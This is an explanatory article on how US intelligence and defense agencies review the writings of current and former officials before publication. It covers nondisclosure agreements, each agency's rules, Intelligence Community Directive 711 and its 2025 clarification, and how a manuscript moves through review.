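# Prepublication Review of Former Officials' Writings in US Defense and Intelligence Agencies

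## Classified information, nondisclosure agreements and the origins of review

In prepublication review, a US government agency examines what a current or former insider has written before anyone without a security clearance may see it. The agency looks for secrets and tells the author which passages to remove or change, known as redactions. CIA officers and contractors are subject to review for life, and must submit a draft before showing it to a publisher, a co-author, a ghost-writer or their own family. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spy service, requires review for soldiers, civilians and contractors. Its *PrePublication Review* page cites Directive 711, a 2024 policy for all US intelligence agencies, as its authority. Every one of those agencies now requires at least some of its former staff to submit their writing for life, according to *How the Biden Administration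 and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*, a reform plan from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University.

The CIA's review board receives more than memoirs. *Reviewing the Work of CIA Authors*, which Hedley wrote in 1998 as the board's chairman, lists theses, op-eds, film scripts, letters to the editor and a cookbook of recipes that officers and their spouses had collected abroad.

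Most of these authors have a contractual duty to submit their writing for review, which comes from the nondisclosure agreement they signed to get access to secrets. The Justice Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires its people to submit a text only where an agreement expressly calls for it. The department encourages everyone else who has seen classified information to submit a text voluntarily if they think it may contain some.

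### What counts as secret

Classified information is information the government has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. President Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, defined the three levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. At each level, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and foreign relations. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information should not classify it. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of law or to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, so it gives reviewers no basis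 for cutting a passage only because it would embarrass an agency.

Two other provisions can lead well-meaning authors to disclose classified information by mistake. Leaked information remains classified, even after newspapers have published it widely. Officials may also classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals a further connection that meets the standard for classification.

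Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is information about intelligence sources and methods that has extra access controls in addition to its classification level. A person with a Top Secret clearance still needs separate admission to the compartment, which requires signing a separate agreement.

A leak does not declassify a fact, so authors care a good deal about official acknowledgment, the government's own public confirmation of a fact. Until about 2014 the CIA would neither confirm nor deny any part in the Predator drone program. Yet Henry Crumpton, a former senior CIA officer, described the program in detail in a 2012 book that the CIA's board had reviewed. In *The “Right to Write” in the Information Age*, an article in the CIA's own journal, Rebecca H. (2016) reported that many intelligence officers found this at least curious.

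Hedley explained that when the CIA's review board clears a text, it is only declining to object, not confirming that the text is accurate. Courts have accepted that a former employee's statements, whatever the person's rank, do not amount to official release. The CIA can therefore refuse to release records on a subject that its own retired officers have already described in print. Hedley also wrote that reviewers may ask an author to cite an open source for a sensitive fact, as a "fig leaf" that points readers away from inside knowledge.

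Review is a form of prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication. Casey explains in *Till Death Do Us Part*, a 2015 study of how agencies run their reviews, that American courts presume strongly against such bars under the First Amendment. The ordinary response to someone who reveals secrets is prosecution after publication, when the public has the text and a court can examine what it disclosed. Prior restraint keeps a passage from readers, so they cannot judge whether removing it was fair.

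Courts have nonetheless upheld review. Hedley understood them to hold that the CIA's agreement is a legitimate prior restraint, provided that the agency deletes only classified information and answers the author within 30 days. The restraint applies to the person who signed the agreement. Rebecca H. noted that judges have not treated the agreement as grounds for stopping publication by third parties, so a newspaper may be free to print information that a retired officer is barred from repeating.

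### What the signer promises

Standard Form 312, the general nondisclosure agreement for classified information, is the most widely used of the main agreements. Its signers promise not to disclose such information and to report to the FBI any attempt by an unauthorized person to get it from them. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must confirm with an authorized official that it is not before they disclose it. This wording does not require signers to consult anyone if they are sure that a chapter contains no classified information.

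Under Form 4414, the agreement for SCI, the signer no longer makes that judgment. The signer must submit any writing that "contains or purports to contain any SCI", any description of activities that produce or relate to SCI, and anything the signer has reason to believe derives from it. This requirement applies to fiction, and the word "purports" extends it to secrets that a novelist invents but presents as real.

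The CIA's secrecy agreement is broader still. Signers must submit everything "intelligence related" that they intend to share with the public, according to a summary on the CIA's website quoted in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (2019), the complaint with which five former officials opened the main constitutional challenge to the system. They must do so before discussing the material with anyone who lacks authorization, and Hedley quoted a further promise to take no steps toward publication without written permission. The agreement is Form 368 and never expires, according to ClearanceJobs, a trade publication for people with clearances. Signers may have trouble checking what they agreed to, because the agency will not give authors a copy of the agreement they signed, even though such agreements are typically not classified, according to a document cited in the complaint. The CIA had given that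 document to the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in a public-records lawsuit.

A CIA officer with access to SCI is subject to all of these agreements. Suppose the officer retires and writes an essay on how the agency recruits analysts, and she is certain it contains nothing secret. Form 312 would not require her to submit it for review, and Form 4414 probably would not either, but the CIA agreement would.

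### From informal reading to a government-wide system

Secrecy oaths existed before any review board. Army codebreaking staff were signing them by 1947, and the CIA has required secrecy agreements since it was created that year. For the next two decades, few former officers wanted to publish, and the CIA's security office and lawyers reviewed the occasional manuscript informally.

That arrangement broke down in the 1970s, when the former CIA officers Victor Marchetti, Frank Snepp and Philip Agee wrote books about the agency's work that appalled their old colleagues. In 1972 the CIA won a court ruling enforcing Marchetti's secrecy agreement. In February 1976 President Gerald Ford ordered all executive-branch employees with access to intelligence sources and methods to sign secrecy agreements. That June the CIA set up its Publications Review Board, now the Prepublication Classification Review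 Board.

Accounts of the board's first years conflict. The plaintiffs in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* wrote that it began by reviewing current employees' writings and added those of former employees in 1977. Rebecca H. wrote that it began with former employees, and that supervisors handled current employees' writings until after 2004. Hedley's insider account of practice in 1998 fits her version better for that period, since supervisors then reviewed their own staff's work and the board stepped in when a senior official asked.

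The duty spread well beyond the CIA under President Ronald Reagan. In 1981 his administration introduced Form 4193, an agreement covering sensitive compartmented information (SCI) that included a review clause, without informing Congress. In March 1983 Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 84, which required agencies to impose such a clause on everyone with access to SCI. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that this would affect about 128,000 people, not counting the CIA and the NSA. Republicans and Democrats in Congress objected. Congress voted to delay the clause, and a House committee prepared a bill to forbid it at most agencies. Reagan suspended the requirement in March 1984, a day before the committee was to take up the bill.

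The suspension changed less than it seemed to, because agencies kept collecting signatures on Form 4193 after Reagan dropped the mandate. The chronology in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* suggests that this form accounted for most of the rapid growth in review agreements in the 1980s, although The Intercept's *Widespread Censorship of Former Government Employees Violates the First Amendment, Lawsuit Says*, a 2019 news report, credited the directive. At least 240,776 people had signed SCI agreements with review clauses by the end of 1985, and about 450,000 by 1988, again excluding the CIA and the NSA. The GAO told Congress at about that time that signers might now be using a successor, Form 4355, or a Defense Department version. Form 4414 is the later agreement of the same kind.

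Nobody seems to have published a reliable current total. The same plaintiffs gave the largest figure, writing in 2019 that the Defense Department had extended the lifetime duty from people with SCI access, who numbered 111,167 in 1983, to all 2.9 million of its personnel, including reservists. That figure covers people bound on paper, excludes everyone who had already left, and is a poor guide to how many people know of the duty. One of the plaintiffs, the Marine Corps veteran Anuradha Bhagwati, had only recently learned that it applied to her. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, who had both served in government, put the number of former employees under review at "hundreds of thousands" in 2015. The gap probably has a lot to do with whether one counts Defense personnel who never saw classified information.

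The figures for manuscripts are firmer, at least at the CIA. The board received 43 submissions in 1977 and reviewed 148 works in 1980. From then until 2003 it handled between 200 and 400 manuscripts a year, according to Rebecca H., and in 2010 more than 1,800. A draft report by the CIA's inspector general, which the plaintiffs in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* cited, put submissions for 2015 at more than 8,400, of which about 3,400 were manuscripts. The manuscript figure is the better comparison with the earlier counts, and it is nearly twice the figure for 2010. The number of pages rose from about 1,000 a year in the mid-1970s to 150,000 in 2014. Other agencies deal with far less. The FBI's board, for example, evaluated 69 works in 2000 and 223 in 2013.

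The CIA itself caused some of this growth. In the late 1990s its senior managers encouraged two well-known officers, Tony Mendez and Gary Schroen, to write their memoirs, and many others followed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The number of classification decisions also grew, though unevenly. Officials made 16 million in 1980, more than 80 million in 2013 according to a government count that Casey cites, and 49.5 million in 2017.

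### The case for review

The best argument for the system is that even careful and loyal authors lack information they need to judge what is safe to publish. A retired officer may describe a dinner with a foreign official in a particular city and see nothing secret in it. But a foreign counterintelligence service that already knows who else was in the city that week may be able to work out who was passing information to the CIA. The danger depends on what the foreign service knows and which operations are still running, and a retired officer no longer has access to that information. Hedley added that the likely damage from a disclosure changes with relations with a country or its intelligence service, so an author who correctly remembers what was sensitive may be wrong about what is sensitive now.

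Readers take a former officer's account as authentic, so a rumor that did little harm in a newspaper may do more in a memoir. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court gave weight to the basic concern that, without review, an employee might decide alone, "innocently or otherwise", to disclose something the agency needed to protect.

A small change is often enough to resolve an objection. Hedley's examples include giving a foreign intelligence contact a vague title such as "senior official", with no link to a service or a country. But one man had spent two years writing about a life the agency could not let him reveal, and was left wondering whether to recast himself as an investment consultant. Hedley reported that only three of more than 600 reviews over two years had led to an appeal. That is a good record, but he was describing the board he chaired, and authors may have had reasons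 other than satisfaction for not appealing.

Clearance also helps the author. Someone who publishes without review risks prosecution over a fact that seemed harmless or had already leaked, whereas someone who submits first has the agency's written answer. Harsh critics use the process too. *The Censorship Machine* (Curlee 2026), a former CIA officer's attack on the Trump administration's treatment of national security staff, went through the CIA's board before it appeared. The protection is limited, however. Rebecca H. wrote that the writer is always responsible for producing an unclassified work, and one agency's approval may not satisfy another. Casey recounts that the Army cleared a memoir by Anthony Shaffer, a retired lieutenant colonel, but the Defense Intelligence Agency objected after reviewers already had copies.

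The plaintiffs in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in keeping genuine national-security secrets, but they objected to the scope of the review system. The government's best argument is that authors cannot tell which harmless-looking facts are dangerous. The awkward consequence is that authors also cannot be left to decide which pages to submit, so the duty to submit has to cover a great deal of writing that contains no secrets.

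## What former officials must submit

The amount of harmless writing a former official must submit depends on where she worked. In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, the appeals court opinion that rejected the main constitutional challenge to review, Niemeyer (2021) described the duty at the CIA, the Defense Department, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. In 2024 the intelligence agencies also received a common directive with a narrower duty. The CIA and the NSA still publish their older rules, so an author from either agency now has two standards to read.

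### Four agencies, four rules

The CIA's Regulation 13-10, dated June 2011, covers anything written or spoken for the public that mentions the CIA, or that mentions intelligence activities on a subject where the author had access to classified information. The agency's current guidance, on its *Prepublication Classification Review Board* page, is broader. It requires authors to submit work on any topic on which they had classified access, even outside their daily duties, and commentary on "foreign events of intelligence interest". A retired analyst who studied the Iranian economy would probably have to submit an article on Iranian inflation even if it never mentioned the CIA. Work on gardening, wine tasting, stamp collecting or sports is normally exempt, but the page lists tattoos among the things to submit. Although the submission requirement is broad, the regulation lets reviewers look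 only for classified information.

Defense Department Instruction 5230.09, *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019, last amended in February 2022 with only administrative changes), requires review of the department's official information if it concerns national security, the military or any of the department's "subjects of significant concern". Official information includes everything the department holds, everything its people learned through their jobs or status, and everything that "relates to" what the department holds. Since the department holds files on most of world politics, "relates to" has almost no limit.

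The same instruction is milder for former personnel. They "will use" the review process to make sure they do not compromise national security "as required by their nondisclosure agreements", and they risk investigation and legal action under the instruction only if they skip review and then disclose classified information. The Department of Defense's review office describes a broader duty than this wording, which could be read as requiring only what former staff agreed to when they signed. Its public FAQ applies the duty to all current, former and retired personnel who had access to the department's information or facilities, or who signed a nondisclosure agreement. This seems to include people who entered a base every day but never saw classified information. The office expressly includes novels and accounts of deployments and wartime experiences among the works that need review.

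A companion rule, Instruction 5230.29, contains the procedures. In mid-2026, a standards catalogue still listed the Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2022) as the instruction's current version. The department now calls itself the Department of War, as on its *Publication Security Review* (2021) page, but these instructions keep the old name.

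Niemeyer relied on the May 2017 version of the NSA's Policy 1-30, which required people writing privately to submit a text only if they doubted whether its contents were unclassified and approved for release. The NSA (2021) had replaced that version in February, four months before the court's opinion. The newer policy requires the agency's approval for any information that a person obtained through working there, even if the author has no doubt that it can be released.

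As exemptions from review, the NSA's policy lists information that is not about the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, information that did not come from the author's time at the NSA, and information unrelated to the author's work there. It is unclear whether a text must meet one of these conditions or all of them. The NSA's web page suggests the stricter reading, because it exempts only material with no information "about or gained through" the author's affiliation, and gives gardening and cooking as examples. The page also lists letters of recommendation, wedding announcements and obituaries among the things to submit.

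The NSA policy also covers other people's books. Suppose a journalist asks a former NSA mathematician to check a draft chapter about the agency. The mathematician must notify the agency, which will treat her comments as a publication of her own. If the chapter itself needs review, she must get the journalist's permission before sending in the relevant pages. There may be a later version of the policy, since the web page gives the limit in Policy 1-30 as 30 business days and the 2021 text has 25.

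ODNI has the broadest wording of the four. Its Instruction 80.04, as revised in August 2016, requires current and former staff to submit any publication that discusses ODNI, the intelligence agencies or "national security". Taken literally, the instruction would require a former ODNI lawyer to submit an op-ed defending steel tariffs if she argued that the country needs steel for warships.

Under its 2007 instruction, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reviewed former employees' work solely for classified information. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that tracks government secrecy, found that the 2014 version dropped this limit and extended to unclassified information that was "otherwise sensitive". The 2007 instruction also let people use their own judgment in informal conversations, whereas the 2014 version required them to submit an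 outline of topics before any unstructured discussion. ODNI said the revised policy was "not significantly different" from its predecessors, which is hard to reconcile with these changes. ODNI's 2016 revision kept the wider aim, which includes preventing harm to the office's own mission. A more recent ODNI notice to former staff and contractors covers "intelligence-related information" in social media posts, books, television and film, a narrower category than national security as a whole.

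### Directive 711 and the people it misses

In 2017 the House and Senate intelligence committees called for a single review policy across the intelligence agencies. In April 2022 the government told the Supreme Court that it was still working on one. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the policy, Intelligence Community Directive 711, on July 12, 2024.

ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025) reproduces the directive, which applies to anyone who handles or has ever handled classified intelligence if an intelligence agency sponsored their access. It covers only private work, not writing done for the government. Because the sponsor matters more than the employer, a congressional aide or a defense contractor falls under the directive if, for example, the CIA sponsored their clearance.

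The directive therefore leaves out much of the Defense Department. It binds the NSA, the DIA and the intelligence branches of the armed services because they count as intelligence agencies, but it does not bind an office that buys tanks. If the department sponsored a tank buyer's clearance and no intelligence agency was involved, she has to follow only the department's own rules. The law professors Goldsmith and Hathaway pointed out this gap in *The ODNI's New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*, a 2024 article in Just Security, an online forum on national security law. They thought the directive probably also left out many people at the State Department and elsewhere.

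Among White House staff, the directive probably covers an officer whom the CIA has lent to the National Security Council and who holds a CIA clearance, but it seems not to cover political appointees and others who got their clearances through the White House. John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, is the best-known example of the second group, because the fight over his memoir took place entirely inside the White House. Haines could not have closed this gap, since a Director of National Intelligence has little authority beyond the intelligence agencies. A president could do so by executive order, but Goldsmith and Hathaway declined to recommend it because they thought the directive too flawed to extend.

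The directive also has awkward consequences for members of Congress, who sign nondisclosure agreements to see compartmented programs. A senator who had seen such material and wanted to criticize the CIA's torture of prisoners in a television interview would therefore have to clear her remarks with the CIA. The Constitution's protection for what she says on the Senate floor does not cover the interview.

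### The fully-informed person

The directive requires a person to submit a work if "a fully-informed person" with access to classified intelligence "might reasonably deem" it to contain or derive from such intelligence. This test concerns classified content, whereas the CIA and ODNI rules concern subject matter. The directive's test may be difficult for an author to apply because the hypothetical reader may know more than the author does.

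Goldsmith and Hathaway argued that nobody can satisfy this test. Suppose a former officer is confident that his article about a foreign port is harmless because, as far as he knows, the United States has never run an operation there. A fully informed person might know of an operation that started there last year and see that one of his paragraphs exposes it, but the officer has no way of finding that out. To be safe, he would have to submit nearly everything with any conceivable connection to government work, including work on programs he had no part in. Goldsmith and Hathaway predicted that agencies would be overwhelmed by harmless manuscripts if people obeyed, and that many people would instead invent their own interpretation or ignore the rule, possibly harming security. They acknowledged that ODNI might only have meant to encourage people to submit when unsure, and urged it to say so.

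Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also published in October 2024, offers a more favorable reading. It takes a fully informed person to be someone who knows the contents of the intelligence they had access to, but not necessarily every fact held by the government that might bear on it. Under this reading, the officer writing about the port would have nothing to submit. The article found little difference between this version of the test and Goldsmith and Hathaway's own proposal to review writings that might reasonably contain or derive from classified information.

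The two articles also made different comparisons. Goldsmith and Hathaway compared the directive with a rule that an author could apply. The October article compared it with the rules already in force, such as ODNI's requirement to submit anything about national security or the FBI's requirement to submit all information its people create or acquire in connection with their duties. Those rules are easy to understand but cover a huge amount of writing, while the directive's test covers less and is harder to apply. On the wording alone, Goldsmith and Hathaway's reading is probably the better one. "Fully-informed" is a strange way to describe someone who knows only what the author knows, and the usual case for review, that an author lacks the full context, supports their reading. But the other reading would make a much more sensible rule, and both articles asked ODNI to clarify.

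### The January 2025 clarification

Haines issued a memo on January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. In it, she acknowledged that some people had thought the test required them to submit everything. She left the directive's wording in place but changed how to apply it.

The hypothetical reader is now a clearance-holder "with access to relevant information" who is knowledgeable about intelligence activities and classification. That person may still know things the author does not, so the memo did not simply adopt the October article's reading. More importantly, the test now depends on what the author believes. An author who thinks a text is unclassified must still submit it if she believes that an informed intelligence professional might reasonably disagree, but not if she has a factual basis for believing that such a professional would not find it classified. The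 officer writing about the port therefore no longer needs to submit his text, because he has no reason to suspect that an operation exists.

The memo may have narrowed the test in a second, less noticed way. The directive covers material that contains classified intelligence or derives from it. The memo repeats both terms at first, but under its working instructions the only test is whether the professional would consider the material classified. An unclassified chapter that grew out of classified work could therefore be exempt under the instructions but still covered by the directive, so an author would take a risk by not submitting it.

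In *A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review* (Just Security, 2025), Goldsmith and Hathaway called the clarification "a major improvement over the original, though not ideal". They read it as making the author's belief decisive, as long as that belief is objectively reasonable. But they found the standard vague, doubted that anyone could write concrete guidance on what an informed professional might conclude, and expected the standard to keep discouraging or delaying some legitimate speech.

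A former official who reasonably decides not to submit a work, but turns out to have published a secret, is still personally responsible for the disclosure. This gives people a reason to submit even when they don't have to, and the memo expressly invites them to do so. The directive also lets an agency demand all intelligence-related writing from anyone who has previously disclosed secrets or broken the review rules.

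### Whether the agencies have changed their rules

Directive 711 appears to be still in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list, on an archived site, includes it, although a banner on the site says all such policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name marks two other directives, on diversity and on gender identity, as withdrawn in January 2025, but not Directive 711.

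The agencies had 180 days, until January 8, 2025, to adopt consistent policies for implementing the directive. Haines explained what the test meant nine days after that deadline.

The DIA has rewritten its public guidance to cite the directive, but it tells people to submit "any nonofficial materials listed on this website", including podcasts and book reviews, and does not mention the fully-informed person or the clarification. The CIA still requires people to submit everything related to intelligence, and its page does not refer to the directive. The NSA's page relies on Policy 1-30 and a Defense Department instruction. ODNI, which issued the directive, does not seem to have published a replacement for its own Instruction 80.04.

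On November 8, 2024, the Defense Department's deputy secretary sent senior leaders a memorandum, *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works*, about works by current and former personnel. The memorandum cites Directive 711, so the department may have wanted to bring staff outside its intelligence agencies closer to those agencies' approach. But the department's public FAQ still includes the broad duty to submit works for review.

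The directive is better read as setting a maximum, as well as a minimum, on what agencies can require former officials to submit. It gives agencies special permission to demand all intelligence-related writing from people with a bad record, which would be pointless if they could demand it from everybody. An agency might defend its older, wider rule by arguing that the directive sets only a minimum. The text gives this some support, because it lists what agencies must require and never expressly forbids them to require more. Authors can do little to hold an agency to the maximum, because the directive creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

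The directive also leaves existing nondisclosure agreements in force. It required agencies to revise their forms for future signers within the same 180 days, and to let people who had signed the old forms exchange them on request. There is little public evidence of new forms or exchanges. A CIA retiree who has not exchanged her agreement is still bound by what she promised when she joined, even if the directive would require less of her.

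### Three invented writings

Under the directive as Haines clarified it, a former CIA officer probably need not submit an op-ed about drone strikes if she takes every fact from presidential speeches and declassified reports. The memo gives almost this case as an example, describing material that cites an unclassified official acknowledgment and discloses nothing beyond it. The op-ed would no longer fit this example if she relied on a leak or added that she saw the same thing happen in two other countries, which would be new information.

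Under the CIA's own rule, she must submit the op-ed anyway because it mentions intelligence activities. A former ODNI official would also have to submit it because it discusses national security. So would a former Defense employee, according to the department's review office. NSA Policy 1-30 lets former employees reuse facts that authorized officials have released, but that permission does not waive review. The NSA's web page exempts only writing that has nothing to do with the agency or intelligence. The directive would therefore make the most difference for the op-ed, if agencies followed it. A cautious author would submit the op-ed while her old agreement stands.

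Suppose the government has acknowledged an operation, and an officer who took part writes a memoir explaining how the team carried it out. She thinks the explanation is probably unclassified. Under a similar example in the memo, she should submit the memoir if she believes an informed professional might conclude that the acknowledgment did not cover the methods. It would be hard for a participant to claim that this had never occurred to her. The four agencies' own rules lead to the same result.

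The NSA policy helps explain why a former official's role matters. When a fact is available from both classified and open sources, NSA reviewers consider how detailed earlier releases were, whether those releases were authoritative or anonymous, what access the author had to classified sources, and how much credibility her experience gives her.

The requirement is less certain for spy novels. The directive applies the same test to fiction as to other writing. An author need not submit a novel if she invents the plot, the agents and the gadgets, and has good reason to think no informed professional would find a real secret among them, but she should if her hero uses a surveillance method that she learned at work. The agencies' own guidance does not make this distinction. The CIA requires approval for fiction about intelligence operations or tradecraft, the NSA lists spy novels among the works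 that need review, and the Defense Department includes novels on military or national security subjects. The agreement for compartmented information could also require review of a convincing invention that the directive exempts.

### The proposed ten-year limit

All three authors would have the same duties if they had left government in 1990. The Knight Institute has proposed limiting review to people who held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access in the past ten years. This would exempt people whose access at that level ended earlier or who never had it. Goldsmith and Hathaway support the limit, with possible exceptions for a few extremely sensitive programs. They also suggested a softer version in which people without classified access for a decade could choose whether to submit, and those who did could not later be punished for anything the government had cleared.

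They argue that old knowledge usually loses its value, so reviewing it wastes the government's time and burdens speech for little benefit. The exemption would remove the requirement to get approval first, which they regard as an exceptional precaution that becomes harder to justify as the years pass. Former officials who published classified information could still be prosecuted.

The main difficulty with a ten-year limit is that some secrets last much longer. A foreign official whom the CIA recruited 12 years ago may still be in his post, and a retired officer is less able than ever to know whether he is. Prosecuting her after she exposed him would not protect him. An exception for sensitive programs would solve part of this problem, but only if it also covered long-serving human sources, whom an officer could have met in ordinary programs. For the very large number of people whose old access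 involved neither, the case for a limit is strong. Haines did not adopt one, and Directive 711 covers people who have handled classified intelligence at any level, however long ago.

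## How a manuscript moves through review and appeal

A retired CIA officer's memoir about a posting abroad might describe a raid that her team planned with an Army unit and phone calls that the NSA intercepted for them. She would send the book to one agency, but at least three may have secrets in it. Directive 711 sets common rules for how the CIA and the NSA handle such a book, while the Defense Department mostly follows its own rules.

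The Pentagon's procedure for privately written works comes from *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (November 2024), which overrides the Department of Defense's older instructions where they conflict. It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. In May 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* listed its expiry date as November 8, 2026, a year later than originally set. The department had promised a permanent policy to replace the memorandum and the older instructions, but in September it still listed those instructions as current. It often extends such memoranda (one from 2013 was still on the May list), so it may well have extended this one again.

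### Submission and first reading

The officer sends her book to the CIA's Prepublication Classification Review Board because, under the directive, former intelligence staff submit their work to the last intelligence agency that employed them. If she had spent 20 years at the CIA and a final year at the NSA, she would send the book to the NSA, which would consult the CIA. People who never worked for an intelligence agency, such as congressional aides, must first find out which agency sponsored their clearance.

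The CIA requires a manuscript to be unclassified when it arrives, although the review is meant to establish whether it is. In practice, authors have to do a first edit themselves. In its checklist, the board tells them to take care not to expose officers and agents, to name regions instead of exact locations, and to rely only on facts that the government has officially released.

At the NSA, the Information Security and Classification Division handles review. Former staff mail it a paper copy of the full and final text, and the agency's security staff verify the sender's identity. According to its web page, the NSA also asks for the intended audience or publisher, any deadline, and written consent from every current or former colleague the author names. The 2021 policy does not require consent from colleagues who hold designated public positions.

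Former Defense staff can submit a manuscript either to the part of the department where they last worked or to its central office, the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR). DOPSR accepts email, paper and discs, but not thumb drives, with a cover letter or message that describes any publication plan. It requires a final text and may return a draft without reading it. Authors must submit the work themselves, not through an agent, a publisher or a lawyer, even one with a security clearance.

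While the officer waits, she may not show the book to outsiders, who under the directive include lawyers without access to classified intelligence. An author in a dispute with the agency may therefore have to describe the disputed pages to a lawyer who is not allowed to read them. The Department of Defense also recommends that its authors not sign a publishing contract until the review is over, so an author who follows both the rule and this advice finishes the book without an editor.

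Review covers only what the author wrote in a private capacity. *Reform of the Intelligence Community Prepublication Review Process* (Bailey 2017) describes the case of Jack Pfeiffer, a retired CIA historian who had written a report for the agency about its internal investigation of the Bay of Pigs operation. After retiring, he asked the CIA to put the report through prepublication review. The agency refused because he had written it as part of his job. The courts agreed, and he had to give back his copy. So our officer could write her own account of an operation, but she could not use review to get an official report released.

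The directive requires an agency to acknowledge a submission promptly and to tell the author about its process, deadlines and whom to contact. NSA reviewers first check that the text falls under their rules and that the submission is complete, then issue a receipt.

At the CIA, a small staff of researchers, reviewers and analysts reads a manuscript first. They work out which of the agency's directorates (its main divisions) have information in it, and whether other agencies need to see it. The Publications Review Board itself has a member from each directorate and one from the director's area, who have worked full-time in the same place since 2007. The board's unnamed chairman described this process in an interview in Intelligence Community News, *How the CIA’s Publications Review Board safeguards the nation*.

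### Subject experts and other agencies

The CIA staff research what is classified themselves and keep up with what outsiders write about the agency. Only someone who knows the operation can answer other questions. For example, an expert on the country where the officer served may know that the agency still uses a meeting place she describes.

The directive requires reviewers to show such experts only the minimum they need, and the experts may not pass it on. The expert on the country should therefore receive the pages about the meeting place, but not the chapter about the officer's quarrels with her boss. Nobody may share a draft with agency staff for any purpose other than the review, except with government lawyers or people with a legal right to see it. On a plain reading, this stops reviewers from giving the press office an early copy to prepare a rebuttal. This restriction matters because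 a memoir may criticize people who still work at the agency, and they would have an interest in reading it first.

Sending the manuscript to other agencies is called referral. The CIA would refer the chapter on intercepted calls to the NSA and the chapter on the raid to the Defense Department. If secrecy allows, the CIA must tell the officer which intelligence agencies have her work and why. The NSA may also consult foreign governments about their information.

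Within the Defense Department, DOPSR coordinates referrals. If the Army receives a manuscript that touches on the work of the Air Force or another part of the government, it must forward the manuscript to DOPSR. DOPSR sent one book about a government UFO program, by James Lacatski and two co-authors, to the DIA, the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security. All three cleared it, according to The Black Vault's *New Documents Detail Slow, Multi-Agency Vetting of Skinwalkers at the Pentagon*, which drew on records released under the Freedom of Information Act.

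The directive's rules for referrals cover only intelligence agencies. They would apply when the CIA consulted the NSA about the officer's book, but not when it consulted an Army combat command about the raid.

### What reviewers may cut

The CIA's board reviews on the narrowest grounds, because the agency's regulation lets it look only for classified information. Under Directive 711, reviewers who notice unclassified material that a law or regulation restricts may also point it out, but they can only request its removal.

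The NSA's policy has broader grounds. Its reviewers decide whether information needs protection under the executive order on classification or under FOIA, and whether the text is consistent with the policies of the NSA, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The reference to FOIA could matter a good deal, because some of that law's nine exemptions are unrelated to national security. The CIA cited one of these, the exemption for internal deliberations, when it refused Pfeiffer's separate FOIA request for the report. An NSA reviewer might cite the same exemption against a former employee's unclassified account of an argument among her managers.

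The NSA's web page has a shorter list: classified information, information awaiting a classification decision, and unclassified information protected by statute. Even this list could be broad. Niemeyer cited a statute that generally prevents other laws from forcing the NSA to disclose its organization, functions or activities, or the names, titles, salaries and number of its employees.

The Defense Department can require an author to remove classified information, information that a statute or regulation protects, and anything the author's nondisclosure agreement covers. In its broadest power, it can also require the removal of other information if the Department "could" show an "identifiable and describable risk to national security". That wording resembles the test for classifying information, but it applies to facts that nobody has classified. The memorandum does not require reviewers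 to demonstrate to the author that the risk exists. An older instruction, which Niemeyer also cited, covers unclassified details that together could expose a secret. For example, the date of a raid, the type of helicopter and the length of the flight might reveal the base the helicopter left from.

Much of the government's restricted but unclassified material is called controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The Defense Department may recommend that an author remove such material, for instance personal details about other people, even where it cannot require the cut.

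Current staff face additional checks, especially when they write as part of their jobs. An NSA employee writing officially needs a manager's approval, and the public affairs office checks the text against the agency's "corporate messaging standards". According to the Department of War, DOPSR also reviews official writing to ensure that it is accurate and represents the department's position. These checks are reasonable for a text that an agency will publish as its own, and they do not apply to a retiree's memoir.

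The rules are less clear for current employees who write privately. The NSA doesn't require them to get a manager's approval, but Bailey wrote that supervisors across the intelligence agencies had considerable discretion to require edits or block release. He recommended that other agencies follow the CIA in using separate tracks for current and former employees.

The FBI's *28 CFR 17.18 Prepublication Review*, which sets out the Justice Department's rule, states that reviewers will not try to delete unclassified statements for being embarrassing or critical. Directive 711 more generally requires reviews to be impartial and "free from political or policy bias". The Justice Department's rule is probably more useful to an author because it describes a specific kind of cut that reviewers may not make.

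### The reply and the negotiation over wording

Once the other intelligence agencies have answered, the CIA's lead reviewer sends the officer a single written reply. The directive requires this reply to cover the whole book and show which passages she may publish unchanged, which she must modify and which she may not publish. A combined reply should help prevent cases like Anthony Shaffer's, in which the Army cleared his memoir before the DIA objected. But one slow agency can delay the entire reply.

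DOPSR can clear a manuscript outright, clear it with required amendments, recommendations, or both, or refuse clearance. If the author does not make the required amendments, the clearance is void. DOPSR supplies replacement wording where it can. It may also ask an author to use pseudonyms, or only first names or ranks, for service members in sensitive units.

The officer can negotiate over the passages that reviewers want changed. The directive requires agencies, as far as practicable, to let reviewers help authors find an unclassified way to make the same point. She might agree to replace the name of a city with "a regional capital", for example. Agencies must also let her point out official disclosures relevant to the book, such as a president's speech about the raid. Some agencies restrict their staff's contact with journalists. Under the directive, submitting a manuscript does not by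 itself make someone a journalist for those rules, so an agency cannot use its media policy to avoid talking to her merely because she submitted one.

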